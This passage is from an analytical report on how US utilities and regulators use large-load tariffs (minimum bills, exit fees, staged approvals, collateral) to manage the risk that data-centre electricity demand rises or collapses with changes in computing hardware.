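PJM tightened its rules for the 2026 forecast. Navarro and Knoll report that it now requires firm commitments for load in the near-term years and discounts less certain projects further ahead. PJM lowered its forecast for the 2026 summer peak by 0.7% from the previous edition and attributed much of its near-term reductions to better vetting. The tighter rules don't account for new hardware, but because PJM revises the forecast every year, it will at least pick up a change in demand once that change appears in the data.

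### Contracts that work whatever the cause

Utilities have begun to protect themselves through large-load tariffs, which set standard terms for customers that need tens of megawatts or more. Martucci (2026) reports in *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* that the number of these tariffs has risen sharply since early 2025. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle reviewed 55 tariffs and similar frameworks and found that minimum contract lengths and minimum bills are now well established, according to the American Public Power Association.

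AEP Ohio, a utility that delivers power but doesn't generate it, has one of the best-known examples. A data centre with a four-year ramp-up must sign for 12 years and pay for at least 85% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. It may leave five years after the ramp-up ends if it pays another 36 months of minimum charges, so a customer that leaves as early as possible still pays for 12 years, the same as one that stays. Customers without strong credit and plenty of cash must also put up collateral worth half of their total minimum charges.

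After AEP Ohio introduced these terms, requests from data centres fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Navarro and Knoll take this as evidence that the tariff drove out speculative projects. They are probably right, but some of the projects might have disappeared anyway. Bessasparis and colleagues note that Georgia Power's expected large loads fell by 6 GW in one quarter of 2025.

Staged approval limits what a utility spends before a customer commits. Dominion Energy in Virginia has customers sign one agreement for engineering, another for construction and a third for electricity service, each more binding than the last. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) also lists feasibility studies before a formal application and reviews of whether a customer's load is growing as promised.

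In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) finds that the operators' proposals include deposits, proof of readiness and cost-recovery contracts, though the details differ by region.

The main strength of these terms is that they don't refer to quantum computers or analog chips. A minimum bill is due whether demand falls because of a new architecture, a recession or a failed business, so nobody has to agree on how likely each cause is.

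### Where the contracts fall short

Dominion's terms, as Navarro and Knoll set them out, show how much protection remains after a large break. A customer that contracts for 100 MW and then installs hardware that needs only 30 MW still pays for 85 MW of transmission and distribution, but only 60 MW of generation. With three years' notice, it can cut its contract by 20% without charge. If the minimums apply to the smaller contract, they fall to 68 and 48 MW. The customer can leave after 14 years, including the ramp-up.

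Suppose the utility built 100 MW of generation for this customer, the plant runs for 30 years, and the break comes just as it opens at the end of the ramp-up. If the customer keeps its full contract for ten years and then pays only for the 30 MW it uses, its payments cover

(60 × 10 + 30 × 20) / (100 × 30) = 40%

of the plant, ignoring interest. Without the minimum bill, they would cover 30%. The contract helps, but most of the cost still falls on someone else unless another customer wants the power. Navarro and Knoll acknowledge a "structural mismatch" between the long horizons of utility planning and the shorter contracts.

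K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) describes an even shorter minimum term of five years after the ramp-up, although utilities must ask for a longer one if they need it to recover their investment.

Other agreements cover only part of the cost. *Duke Energy comes to an agreement on long-sought large load tariff* (WFAE, 2026) describes a settlement in North Carolina between Duke Energy and data centre operators, which still needed the state regulator's approval at the time. Data centres would pay upfront for substations that serve only them, but all customers would initially share the cost of wider transmission upgrades. A data centre that left early would pay only a fraction of what it still owed. An environmental group objected that the deal does not make data centres pay for new power plants.

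Regulators can weaken the terms too, because they also want to attract investment. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that Texas dropped a proposed non-refundable fee and gave projects more time to start drawing power. *FERC approves Duke large load transmission rules despite cost-shift concerns* (Howland, 2026) reports that FERC commissioner David Rosner called consumer protections "inadequate across the country" when the agency approved Duke's rules in October 2026.

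A break could also make many customers fail at once. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel notes that some smaller data centre companies borrow against their GPUs. If a new architecture made those GPUs nearly worthless, the companies could lose their customers and their access to loans in the same year, and the utility would be trying to collect exit fees from several bankrupt firms. Collateral posted with the utility would cover part of the fees, but a utility that set the amount based on past failures of individual companies would probably have asked for too little.

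Minimum bills don't help when a break raises demand. The useful contract term in that case is the limit on how much power a customer can draw. The *DELTa Tariff Characteristics and Trends Across the US* slides (2026) note that AEP Ohio can suspend service to a customer that draws far more than its contract allows. This protects the grid from a sudden surge, but an operator whose new machines have opened a profitable market will ask for a bigger connection or build somewhere else. The utility can provide the bigger connection quickly only if it has already prepared a site.
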